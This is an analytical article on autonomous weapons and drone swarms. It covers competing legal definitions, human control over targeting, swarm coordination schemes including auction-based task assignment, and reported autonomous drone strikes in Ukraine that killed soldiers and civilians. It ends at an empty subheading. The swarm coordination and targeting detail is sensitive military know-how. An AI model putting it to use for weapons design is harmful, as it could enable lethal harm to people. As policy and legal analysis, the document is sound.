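# Autonomous drone swarms, lethal targeting decisions and competition with authoritarian states

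## Autonomous weapons, degrees of human involvement and the law of targeting

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons are older than modern AI: Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count among them missiles that home on radar, missile interceptors and even landmines. Drones have made the subject pressing, because a small aircraft can now carry a camera and a computer that recognises a vehicle, and can keep going when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Drones can also operate as a swarm, a group that coordinate with one another and divide tasks. (Many drones that many pilots fly separately are not a swarm.)

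Governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much of the decision to use force should pass to autonomous weapons. The disagreement is partly legal and moral and partly strategic. A common strategic argument is that authoritarian rivals, above all Russia and China, will accept less human control over their weapons, and that democracies will have to do the same or lose. Both parts of the disagreement depend on what exactly a person hands over to the machine, and people use the terms for this inconsistently. Manufacturers add to the confusion by describing their products in whatever terms win contracts, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out.

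### The steps of an attack

To attack a single vehicle, an armed force has to find it, identify what it is, select it from among other candidates, approve the attack, strike, and assess the result. NATO's joint targeting cycle divides this work into more steps, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Political guidance determines which kinds of target planners may consider. Analysts locate candidates, compile information on each and test the intelligence behind it, and a validation stage determines whether each candidate is a lawful objective. Planners then nominate and rank the remaining candidates, and immediately before the strike the crew has to confirm that the object in front of them is the target that went through these steps. For fleeting targets, the same checks run faster, in stages called find, fix, track,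 target, engage, exploit and assess.

Software can do much of the work of targeting without making the weapon autonomous. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with social media posts and uses image-recognition models to detect and track vehicles. Other decision-support systems go further and nominate targets. People still order the strike, though how carefully they do so can vary. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats decision support as a separate subject and says states should consider holding separate international talks on it.

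Other software is built into the weapon. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from 2012 and took its current form in 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, reprints it with notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive's category of "semi-autonomous" weapons allows for software that acquires, tracks and identifies possible targets, alerts an operator to them, ranks the ones the operator has selected, times the shot and guides the weapon to the target. These functions are compatible with human selection as long as an operator decides which individual targets, or which specific group of targets, to engage.

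So the step that matters is the choice of the particular object, and with it the engagement decision, which is the decision to use force against a particular target at a particular time. Even here, no weapon does all of the selecting. People choose the category of target, set the confidence that a match must reach, and build the target profile, which is the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. *Target profiles* (2020), by the advocacy group Article 36, proposed that concept as the building block for any definition. In his Lieber Institute article, Sari therefore replaces the question of whether the machine selects with the better question of which selection tasks humans perform before activation and which the machine performs after it.

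### Three definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention (Outlook India, 2026). The weapon's sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile (Outlook India, 2026).

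The Pentagon's definition is similar. An autonomous weapon system is one that can "select and engage targets" by itself "once activated", with no "further intervention by an operator".

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Paragraph 25 of the report describes a *lethal* autonomous weapon system as a combination of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with "loss of life" as the result, and it must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari quotes this description and analyses it part by part in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

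The experts removed "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it alongside "select" and "engage" that December. With three functions listed, someone can claim a token human contribution to one of them and argue that the weapon falls outside the definition. Sari would have kept "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification, which is roughly the position the ICRC and the Pentagon already take.

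Paragraph 25 omits the words "once activated" and "further". In the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions, those words make a weapon autonomous if it picks the target after activation, whatever people did beforehand. Sub-paragraph A has a similar effect. Its first sentence keeps a system inside the characterisation even where a human has set the potential targets or their characteristics, and its second excludes systems that engage a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have determined. The phrase "specific group of targets" worried several delegations. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Bangladesh asks for "a group of specific targets" instead, so that nobody could read the words as permission to name a category and let the machine find its members. According to an automatic United Nations transcript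 of 4 September (not an official record), the chair kept the original word order but put on record an understanding that the personnel themselves must have determined the group, such as a particular formation, and that a class of targets within which the system finds its own does not qualify. The Pentagon made the same distinction in its 2023 revision, which added that a particular model of tank is not a "specific target group" but a particular formation of tanks is. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision.

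The definitions differ on whether capability or intended use determines a weapon's classification. The chair understood the words "is capable of" to govern all of paragraph 25, and considered a system's design purpose and primary function irrelevant. The Pentagon takes intention into account, defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" what an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The drones appear to be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but on a literal reading of paragraph 25 they are lethal autonomous weapons however operators use them. The paragraph does not settle whether a mode that an army has locked still counts as a capability.

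The phrase "operating together" raises a different difficulty. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same thing. Sari doubts this in his EJIL: Talk! post, and his doubt seems well founded. In a network, one sensor may spot a possible target, a computer elsewhere may validate it and whichever weapon is nearest may strike, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which combination is the weapon, and states might have to put sensors and analytical software through the legal review that new weapons require. The ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions refer to a weapon or a weapon system and do not address this problem.

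Lastly, only paragraph 25 refers to loss of life. The ICRC's definition covers any application of force, and the Directive applies to both lethal and non-lethal force (though not to mines or cyber capabilities). Panama objected during the talks that the law of war has no such threshold, since it also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. A companion clause, already in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), softens the condition by keeping a system within the characterisation even if an army can use it merely to injure people or destroy objects. The condition may also exclude very little, because a system need only be capable of causing death. As Lundgren and Wood note, debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, so a great many weapons built only to hit equipment are "capable of" causing death.

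### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses a simpler scheme. A human is *in* the loop if a person must approve each attack, *on* the loop if a person can watch and stop it, and *out* of the loop if a person can do neither. Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal classes. Just Security matches "in" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to its "operator-supervised" autonomous ones, but the two schemes sometimes conflict. Nobody can call back a fire-and-forget missile, so the human is out of the loop during its flight, yet the Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous as long as the crew launches it so that its seeker will most probably find only the targets they selected. A weapon's label can also depend on the mode in use at the time, since the Aegis system on US Navy ships and the Army's Patriot batteries both have several modes with different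 levels of autonomy.

A worse defect is that the labels describe what a person may do but not what the person knows. An operator who watches a building for an hour and sees who goes in before approving a strike is in the loop, but so is one who has a few seconds to approve a strike on a shape highlighted on a screen. The second operator is far more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Supervisors' knowledge varies just as much, and a person on the loop who has no independent view of the target can stop an attack but has no particular reason to. People out of the loop also differ in what they know. One may have sent a weapon towards a radar whose position scouts confirmed ten minutes earlier, while another may have sent one to search a district he knows almost nothing about.

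This is why lawyers and diplomats have proposed other standards. Many of them refer to meaningful human control, which means involvement that is informed, timely and effective enough for a person to shape an attack and be accountable for it. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but has never specified which levels are appropriate. US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances.

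### Four cases

A *remotely piloted drone* is not autonomous under any of the three definitions, because the pilot sees the target through the camera, chooses it and fires. This is true even if software holds the aircraft steady or highlights vehicles on the screen. The only doubt arises if the drone also carries software that could complete an attack without the pilot, since paragraph 25 may then cover it through the words "capable of".

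*Terminal guidance* is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has already chosen, such as a vehicle the pilot has marked. The Directive lists it by name as semi-autonomous, sub-paragraph A excludes it from paragraph 25, and under the ICRC's definition the person has selected the target. All three classifications rest on the assumption that the drone hits what the pilot marked, which is fair over a few seconds. Ireland told the other delegations that the assumption becomes less fair the longer a system operates and the further it travels, because the operator's assessment goes out of date, and it called the exclusion a loophole for that reason. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The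 Directive is unclear on whether the drones may then search the area for tanks that presumably belonged to the formation. It seems more natural to say that the human choice has lapsed and that the drones are now looking for a type of object.

A ship's automatic missile defence is autonomous by the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions, since in its automatic mode it detects, selects and shoots at targets without human intervention. It is also the kind of autonomous weapon that causes the least alarm. The Directive exempts operator-supervised systems from the special approval by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need, if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack and fire at equipment rather than people. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered such systems on uncrewed vessels. Whether paragraph 25 covers a ship's missile defence depends on the paragraph's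 reference to loss of life. Incoming missiles have no crew, but a defence that can also shoot down crewed aircraft is capable of killing, so the better reading is that the paragraph covers it.

The last case is the *drone sent to an area to find a type of object*. Israel's Harpy has worked this way since the early 1990s. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar switches off, it breaks off the attack. People have decided that hostile radars are fair targets and have assembled the library, but the weapon selects which radar to attack and when. This makes it an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's and the Pentagon's definitions, and also under paragraph 25 unless someone can show that a strike on a radar is incapable of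 killing its crew. If the radar library were replaced with a camera and software trained to recognise trucks, the classification would stay the same, but the chance of a wrong match would rise because civilians drive trucks and do not run air-defence radars.

### The rules of targeting and whom they bind

The law of war places three main duties on attackers. *Distinction* means that they may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian property, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. *Precautions* apply before and during an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that the target is what they think it is, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and, where several objectives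 would bring a similar advantage, pick the one that endangers civilians least.

These rules bind states, the parties to a conflict (including armed groups) and individuals. In the December 2025 GGE on LAWS text, the experts had provisional consensus that the rules do not bind machines and that nobody can therefore transfer responsibility to a machine. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which spells out the duty to verify targets, does not bind every state. Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, put on record that it reads the 2026 report as adding nothing to its existing obligations. The US military's manual nevertheless requires its forces to confirm that the object of an attack is the intended target.

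Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divides target verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether a given kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object is of that kind. People can complete all four before launch if a person selects the target, but not if the weapon does. They can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but not whether an object the weapon later detects is a launcher or a civilian vehicle. Proportionality raises the same problem, because the harm to bystanders depends on where the target turns out to be.

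Lawyers also dispute how specific the target must be at launch. The law forbids attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". According to SIPRI (2023), some argue that a whole class of targets can count as one, while others disagree.

The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation and that only humans may judge whether it is lawful. The user must therefore be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, over the whole area and period of its operation. Sari objects that there is nothing yet to verify at activation, and that if no machine may perform any part of the legal assessment, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw. He is right about the timing, but the ICRC's position is stronger than his objection suggests because it includes tight limits on targets, area and duration. If a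 weapon can hit only warships, in an empty stretch of sea, for one hour, a person can judge beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful, and little depends on how the machine matches objects to its target profile. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Its counter-example is a bus that carried troops for a while and has gone back to carrying civilians, a change that no target profile of a bus would include.

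Outside such narrow settings, according to the Lieber Institute article, commanders have three ways to meet their obligations once the weapon is in the air. The weapon can send its picture back and wait for a person to judge, but this loses the speed that made autonomy attractive and needs a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. Its software can make the judgement, but it is widely agreed that current systems cannot judge proportionality. Or designers can program the weapon to break off whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle. This last option is the least technically demanding, but it would rule out strikes near a parked civilian car as well as near a person, because damage to civilian property also requires a proportionality judgement.

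## Drone swarms and where the targeting decision is made

Any drone attack requires a choice of target, and an attack with several drones also requires deciding which drone goes to which target, and when. Software can make those assignments while people still choose the targets, or it can choose the targets as well. Someone watching from the ground would probably not notice the difference.

### Salvos, one-operator groups and swarms

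Artem Veselov complains in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) that "swarm" is one of the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, routinely applied to Russia's large attacks with Shahed drones. Those attacks are salvos, in which one side launches many weapons at about the same time and each flies its own course. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, said in July 2026 that this gives defenders time to react (Rozouvan, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*). He said the Russians try to launch hundreds of drones at once, but the drones do not arrive together after a flight of 200 kilometres.

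A group controlled by one operator is more manageable. The operator works through a planning application or a ground station, and software handles the flying. Robert Tollast, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" best describes current technology. He cites a 2007 study that predicted one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, and puts today's figure at 100. Pasika, from the Ukrainian firm Sine Engineering, is roughly this kind of system. Its drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator identifies targets and orders them to strike.

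In a swarm, the drones themselves coordinate. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, sets no minimum size because some experts accept a swarm of two and others want at least 40. The 1,218 drones that performed at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm, despite their number, because an external computer commanded all of them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which also requires that coordination be decentralised and that each drone follow fairly simple local rules.

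The three differ in what happens when one drone is shot down. In a salvo, the others carry on. In a one-operator group, the operator has to send a replacement. In a swarm, another drone takes over the task without an order. Some weapons, such as Russia's V2U attack drone, fall near the boundary because they coordinate only in a very simple way. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a March 2026 *Economist* article in The Straits Times, describes V2Us with wings of different colours. A red drone might go for the most important target and an orange one for the next, but if the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone attacks the red one's target instead.

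### Central, hierarchical and decentralised coordination

Jamming can cut the radio link between the operator and the group without cutting the links among the drones, or the reverse. The consequences depend on how the designers have arranged the group.

Under *central* coordination, one drone acts as controller. It receives the operator's orders, turns them into instructions for each of the others, and keeps track of what every drone is doing. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the controller to an air traffic control tower. A person can intervene through the controller, even to change a single drone's task, and the group's behaviour is comparatively easy to predict. However, losing the controller can cripple the whole group. Designers can reduce this risk by programming a rule for replacing it, for instance with the drone that has the lowest tail number or is flying highest. This works only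 if the replacement carries the necessary equipment.

Under *hierarchical* coordination, the operator's orders go to several squad leaders, which pass instructions to the drones below them. Each leader holds the information about its own squad, so destroying one leader disables only that squad. A person can also redirect or recall a single squad. However, each order passes through more layers, and the delay grows with the size of the group. For that reason, one expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed thought the arrangement worked best in small groups.

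*Decentralised* coordination has no central controller or leaders. The operator broadcasts a goal to all the drones, or picks a behaviour from a library preloaded on them, and each drone computes its own part. Each has only its own sensor readings and what its neighbours send, so there may be no complete record anywhere. The group has no single point of failure and can work with very little communication, or with none if the drones react to one another's movements as fish in a school do. A library of set behaviours makes the group more predictable than a broadcast goal does, but works poorly in situations the programmers did not foresee.

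In a decentralised swarm, a person can usually intervene only on the group as a whole, by changing its goal, switching its behaviour, or limiting the area and time in which it operates. When US Air Force planners tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from military aircraft, they asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones worked out their routes in the air, so the planners had to learn to specify a "box" of airspace instead. A person supervising a large swarm also watches a combined display rather than a hundred video feeds, and Longo points out that software has already filtered, merged and ranked what appears on it.

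If jamming cuts the operator's link to a decentralised swarm, the drones can continue the mission. Armies want this property, but it also means the operator can no longer call off the attack. The only controls left are those set before launch, such as a geographic boundary or a rule for lost contact. RUSI notes that making drones turn back when they meet electronic warfare is not technically hard. The people who configure the drones therefore largely decide whether they turn back.

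Real systems mix these arrangements. For example, a swarm may follow a leader along its route but share data without one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no single arrangement that was best on all four of predictability, resilience, speed and ease of human influence.

### Dividing tasks by auction

Drones without a leader need a way to divide tasks among themselves. One common method is an auction, in which each drone assigns a number, called a bid, to each task and sends its bids to the others.

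Suppose drones A, B and C must search three areas. Each drone bids the number of minutes it would need to reach each area. The lowest bid wins, and no drone may take more than one area.

| Drone | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 |

If the drones auction the areas in the order north, east, south, A wins the north with a bid of 4. C then wins the east with a bid of 7 against B's 9, and B has to fly 12 minutes to the south, for a total of 23 minutes. If the drones instead accept the lowest bid in the table, then the lowest that remains, and so on, A takes the north (4), C the south (6) and B the east (9), for a total of 19 minutes. The best division sends B north, A east and C south, and takes 17 minutes. Neither rule finds it, because both start by giving A the area nearest to it.

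The drones don't need an auctioneer if they all have the same table and apply the same rule, because they all compute the same result. If their tables differ, their results can conflict. Suppose jamming stops A's bids from reaching B, and the drones assign the areas in order. A and C still compute the division above, with B in the south. But the lowest bid for the north in B's table is B's own 5, so A and B both fly north and no drone searches the south.

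If C drops out, the others can rerun the auction and divide its work among themselves. Bids in a real system would depend on more than distance. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention payload, for example, since a drone without the right sensor or weapon should not win the task.

### When the tasks are targets

If the three areas were replaced with three vehicles to destroy, the arithmetic would be the same, and most of the software could be too. The important question is how the vehicles got on the list.

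An operator may have chosen the targets by marking three particular vehicles on a screen. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe this arrangement, in which a human decides which target to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm settles which of its members will carry out the attack. Lorenz Meier, the head of the American company Auterion, says its product Nemyx works this way. The operator selects the targets, the drones attack them in order of priority, and if one drone fails, another takes over its target. Because people have chosen every target, the auction only matches weapons to them.

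Even when an operator marks the targets, the swarm's software sets the time of each strike, and a vehicle that stood alone when it was marked may have a bus beside it by then. If the operator marks five vehicles for three drones, the bidding formula also determines which two survive. A formula that rewards short flights will leave the distant ones unstruck, whatever their military importance.

In another arrangement, the software draws up a list of targets and a person approves it. British companies tested a swarm of eight quadcopters in Wales that worked roughly this way, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which relays a report in *The Telegraph*. Two drones scouted ahead, the swarm picked targets, and a human approved the strike. How much control that approval gives the person depends on whether it covers one target or the whole list, and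 on how much they can check in the time available.

Lastly, the operator may supply only an area, a period and a target profile. The drones search, every object that matches the profile goes on the list, and the auction assigns it to a drone. A person has approved the mission knowing its purpose, but nobody has chosen any of the objects that the drones strike. That makes the swarm an autonomous weapon system on what Lundgren and Wood call the standard view, which the Pentagon and the Red Cross share. The order can be even more abstract. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite a NATO publication on drones that pursue a numerical goal, such as minimizing the damage that fast attack boats do to a ship. An armed swarm with that goal would have to rank the boats itself.

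It would also be hard to say afterwards which machine made the choice. Drone A's camera may have produced the match, B may have won the auction because it was closer, and B may have been closer only because C had run out of battery. If A's match was wrong, B could strike the wrong object unless the designers made B check it again with its own camera.

A mission can also shift from one arrangement to another. Drones using a library of set behaviours may begin by dividing up search areas, then track or even attack the object they are looking for once they find it. An operator who ordered a search with that library has also approved the attack, perhaps without giving it much thought.

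### Emergent behaviour

A group's behaviour is emergent if it arises from its members' interactions with one another and their surroundings, while each member follows only local rules, none of which describes the behaviour. The usual example is the shape of a flock of starlings, in which each bird responds to the birds near it and none has a plan of the flock. Engineers often want emergence. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi lists self-organisation, which allows simple machines to do complicated work together, among the founding principles of swarm robotics.

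Emergent behaviour can appear when every drone works as designed, so it differs from a malfunction, which is a departure from the specification, such as a dead motor, a corrupted message or a programming error. It also differs from surprise, which depends on what the operator expected. If a swarm has formed the same ring in fifty tests, the ring is still emergent even though the operator expects it. An operator who has not read the manual may also be surprised by a turn that is not emergent, because a programmer wrote it into the drone's code.

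In a group of V2U drones, for example, if smoke hides the red drone from the orange one, the orange drone may attack the red one's target out of turn, and the drones behind may move up with it. The group then no longer follows the order of attack its operators set, even though nothing has broken and each drone has followed its rule. An operator who had thought carefully about the rule could have predicted this.

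Such predictions are feasible for a few drones in a queue but much harder for large groups. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out a group's behaviour from the rules its members follow. Even a thorough test of one drone therefore cannot establish what fifty will do, so testers have to fly the whole group in conditions close to those of its use. "The behaviour was emergent" is also a weak excuse after a bad strike, because somebody chose to send out a group whose collective behaviour nobody had tested well enough.

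### What swarm software has done in Ukraine

The 2020 UNIDIR study stated that no military swarm was yet operational. The strongest claims that this has changed come from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine that listed on the Nasdaq in March 2026. Swarmer (2026) says its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 and advertises that one operator can control hundreds of machines. The first figure counts missions in which the software gave some support, whether or not the drones divided the work among themselves. The company also describes swarms that "reassign targets in midair", but it did so when announcing a system for intercepting drones that it and three partners had not yet put together.

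To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from September 2025, gives far more modest numbers. Its main source besides the company is a senior Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times. He usually flew three drones and knew of others who had flown eight, while the company had tested 25. As a customer he is not a neutral observer, but he had no obvious reason to play the product down. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. In a typical attack on a trench, a scout drone maps the route for two bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which one releases its bombs and when. The mission takes three people instead of nine.

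The officer also said that the drones at first exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. This may well have been an emergent fault, since each drone's messages could have been harmless by themselves. Some Ukrainian analysts told *The Economist* that mature swarms of a few dozen drones were two or three years away, largely because the radio networks that connect them are hard to scale up.

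People without a stake in the company are more reserved. Tollast told the *Journal* that the Ukrainian operations fell short of what many would call a full swarm, though he found even a little autonomous coordination impressive. In July 2026 he wrote that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Pavlenko said that month that swarming software existed but was "not combat proven yet". Danylo Tsvok, who directs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said drone swarms were "in the test phase" in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that works on rival autonomous drone technology, told the same reporters that swarms were completely overrated.

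These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Pavlenko counts a group as a swarm only if it strikes a target without an operator's involvement, and Tollast uses the term for hundreds of drones that react intelligently together. Three drones that settle the order of their attack meet neither standard, but they do coordinate and divide tasks. There is fairly good evidence that Ukrainian units have repeatedly used small teams of this kind, but poor evidence that they have used much larger ones. Russian commentators reported strikes by 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones on a narrow front in March 2026, and *The Economist* said swarms might have played a role, but that many drones could equally have been an ordinary salvo.

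Accounts of Swarmer's system differ on who chooses the target. The *Journal* reports that the operator gives the drones a zone to search for an enemy position and the command to engage once it is spotted. *The Economist* reports that the operator uses the scout to find a target, which the bombers then attack automatically. Alex Fink, who runs the company's American side, told blue News that either pilots carry out the attack by hand or operators select the targets and the drones do the rest. He said that nobody could yet trust the technology to judge whether a target was relevant.

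If a person looks at what the scout drone has found before the bombs fall, the software only divides the work among the drones. If the person gives the command to engage first and the software then finds the target, no human has chosen that specific target, and the system is an autonomous weapon. Swarmer says a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, but that description would arguably also cover a command given before anyone has seen the target.

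## Drones that have chosen their own targets in combat

In most drone attacks in Ukraine, a person picks the target, even if software steers the drone on its final approach. A few reports describe attacks in which people chose only an area and software selected a target within it. These reports vary widely in quality, and the oldest and most famous is among the weakest.

One reported case comes from Libya in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar, who controlled the east. A UN panel of experts reported the following year that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops, and that such weapons needed no data link to an operator to attack. The panel did not show that any Kargu-2 had picked its own target in Libya, or attribute any death to one, but many news outlets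 took the report to mean that an autonomous weapon had killed people for the first time. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, and nobody has established which mode the forces in Libya used.

### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones in combat two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice about that report, says the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten of them flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. They cut their communications link, searched with onboard AI and attacked what they found. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*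 (2026) that they killed at least two soldiers.

If this is accurate, people chose the area, software chose the targets, and nobody could have stopped the attack once the drones had cut the link. But the claim comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones and supplies drone technology. He described the test at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, and said of the weapon, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The deaths were inferred from a later check of the area by piloted drones. Even if such a check finds bodies, it can't establish how the attacking drones came to attack those particular men.

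Kyiv has not confirmed the test. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a human. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to tell an impressive story, but his account also embarrasses the government that buys drones like his, so it isn't obviously just advertising.

Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, raises a different doubt in Salon. She mentions reports that the drones were "preprogrammed", which would make it uncertain whether they selected their own targets. The crew may have loaded the coordinates of trenches that scouts had already found, in which case people chose the targets. But if the crew loaded a boundary and an instruction to attack any person inside it, the drones were autonomous weapons. Kokhanovskyy's boast is compatible with either, though it suggests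 that the software did little to tell soldiers from civilians, and that the people who drew the boundary had to be sure no civilians were inside.

### Russia's V2U

There is far more physical evidence about the V2U, the Russian attack drone whose coloured wings seem to help the members of a group recognise one another. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known use in combat to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist who inspects recovered drones, was reporting 30 to 50 flights a day. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate then published an analysis of the parts. It said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module for running AI models.

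Russia's early V2U drones carried a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and an operator could fly them by hand using the drone's camera. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link. Nobody could have steered or recalled those drones after launch.

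CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat. The V2U drone's lack of a modem is not enough to support that conclusion by itself, because a drone with no link might be flying to coordinates that people chose, as many missiles do. The V2U can apparently navigate this way by comparing the ground below with stored images. Its software is better evidence, because it reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and assigns each one to a category. A drone flying to a fixed point has little need for such a network. But the network's presence does not establish which categories Russia trained it to attack, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* described that as unclear in June 2025.

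Writers most often cite an incident in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle above the village, then dived at vehicles near a parcel office and at people in a market. CSIS says the drones had left a preplanned mission after detecting the crowd, and treats this as a sign of both autonomous target selection and group decision-making. The evidence does not establish this. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still had modems, so an operator may have been watching in May and may have picked the market. Seeing the drones from the ground or examining their remains would not rule this out.

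John Hardie's Long War Journal article is more careful. If the targets were civilian and the drones did find them autonomously, he says, the software may be bad at telling civilian vehicles from military ones, or Russia may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them. Blame would be very different in the two cases, because the first is a technical failure and the second is a human decision about which vehicles to target.

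### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 3 July 2026 Beskrestnov warned that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of another drone, the Molniya, "en masse" in the city of Zaporizhzhia. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," he added, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026). Such detectors pick up radio signals, which these drones do not send.

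Three days later Russian operators launched about six Molniyas towards a petrol station in the city, 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. *The New York Times* published an investigation on 24 August, and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* relays its main findings. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the *Times* that these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

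Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the investigation's evidence, which came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. The Molniyas had video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. This is strong evidence that nobody was flying them or could call them off. Investigators also found Jetson Orin computers inside, but as with the V2U, this shows only that the drones had enough computing power to recognise objects.

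The most important evidence was on the computer, which the experts could read because the Russians had not encrypted it. They found images of terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of objects it had learned to recognise and attack. The target was probably the station's propane tanks. Only the code is direct evidence of how the drone chose what to hit, and the public is relying on a description of it from Ukrainian officials, whose country is a party to the war.

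The *Times* checked part of the account. Its reporters saw the wrecks of two drones that had failed to explode and photographed the Nvidia module in each. Meduza points out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The claim that this drone was autonomous is therefore partly an inference from its resemblance to the others. The inference is reasonable, because the drones were of one type and Russia was sending them at the same city.

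#### The target or the aim point

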